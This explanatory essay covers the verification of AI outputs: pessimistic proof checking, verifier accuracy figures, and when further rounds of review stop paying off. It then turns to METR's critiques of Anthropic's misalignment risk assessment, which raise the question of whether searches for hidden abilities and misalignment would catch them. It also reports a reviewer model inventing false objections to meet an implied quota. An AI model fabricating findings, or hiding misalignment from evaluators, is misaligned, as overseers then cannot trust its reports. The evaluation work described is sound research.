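In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) grade mathematical proofs with a verifier that checks each proof eight times, and they accept a proof only if it passes every check. They call this rule pessimistic verification. Errors in difficult proofs often look plausible, so only some of the checks may detect the critical error. If those checks are in the minority, a majority vote would accept the flawed proof.

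Suppose each of eight checks catches 30% of flawed proofs and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, and a single objection is enough to reject a proof. If the checks are independent, together they catch 94% of flawed proofs but also reject 34% of sound ones. A proof that had an 80% chance of being sound beforehand has a 98% chance if it survives. If all eight checks make exactly the same mistakes, that chance rises only to 84%, the same as after one check. Dong's eight readings also flagged a program after a single objection, and their result was near the bottom of this range.

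The rule suits mathematics because one false step can invalidate a whole proof. It works less well when most errors in a result are small, unless an adjudicator checks the objections. In the independent case, an adjudicator who correctly dismissed every false objection would restore the 34% of sound proofs that the rule wrongly rejects and keep recall at 94%.

Kong and colleagues also tested general-purpose models on 888 proofs that experts had judged. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 79% of the valid proofs and rejected 73% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% and rejected 38%. Acceptance by GPT-5.5 therefore multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by about 3.0, compared with about 1.6 for Claude. However, the stricter GPT-5.5 also rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs.

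Some of those rejections were correct but gave the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues also required the explanation to match the experts', GPT-5.5's score fell from 73% to 55%. An adjudicator who examined only the stated reason might therefore have dismissed about a quarter of its correct rejections and let the flawed proofs survive.

### When to stop

More rounds of review eventually produce mostly false objections. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the 30 pieces of work with planted errors from the earlier experiments. One review found 53% of the errors and raised 5.2 false objections per piece. When the reviewer could ask questions, read the author's answers and review again, it found 61% of the errors but raised 8.5 false objections per piece. In half of the pieces, the second round found no new planted error.

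According to Song, the first round finds the easy errors, and a reviewer who then has to find new ones starts inventing them, as a reviewer with a quota might. In one case, only one of the second round's seven new findings was real. Reading the author's answers also led the reviewer to criticise them instead of the work, and telling it not to helped only a little.

Song concludes that one round is best, but the score used penalises false and repeated objections as well as missed errors, so one round may not be best for every use. The second round added about 0.37 real errors and 3.2 false objections per piece, so an adjudicator would check about ten new objections for each new error. The second round is clearly worthwhile if a script can check an objection in seconds and an error would ruin a year's work, but probably not if each check takes a maintainer a day.

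The same reasoning applies to repeated readings. In Dong's study of short programs, the eighth reading raised the share of flaws found by 1.9 percentage points. The first seven had missed about 72% of the flaws, so the eighth caught less than 3% of those that remained. If a program has an 80% probability of being correct before the eighth reading, surviving that reading can raise the probability by at most about 0.4 percentage points. At that point a project would do better to spend its money on a different method.

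Two refuters who work separately can also help estimate how many errors remain. Suppose one finds six confirmed errors, the other finds five, and three appear on both lists. The second refuter found three of the first one's six, which suggests that it catches about half of all errors. Its five errors then imply a total of about ten, of which the two refuters have found eight. Refuters who share blind spots will overlap more and make the total look smaller than it is, so a high estimate of remaining errors is a better reason to keep looking than a low one is to stop.

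### A conclusion that survives without its argument

A refuter can reject the argument for a conclusion and still accept the conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supported its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment, where an AI model pursues aims its developer did not intend, with eight claims. They included claims that the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm.

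Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

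That last doubt is about recall. Anthropic had searched its models for misalignment, and they had passed. If the search would often have missed severe misalignment, the odds multiplier is close to 1 and passing is little evidence of safety. The models may still be safe, but the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, in this case from what they were unable to do.

The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the wider access that Anthropic later promised to outside evaluators. They could look for gaps in the argument but could not repeat the tests behind it. Anthropic could also have blocked or redacted the review, but it did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. Readers still need to know when a producer has this power, because the reviews that producers allow to be published will tend to be more favorable than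 all the reviews written.

METR had previously judged a conclusion separately from the support for it. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. In November, with much more access to private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

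The argument that survives determines how long the conclusion will last. If good training had been the main reason for the low risk in July, the same methods might have kept a stronger model safe. But the October reviewers accepted limited ability as the reason, so the conclusion needs a new check each time Anthropic trains a more capable model.
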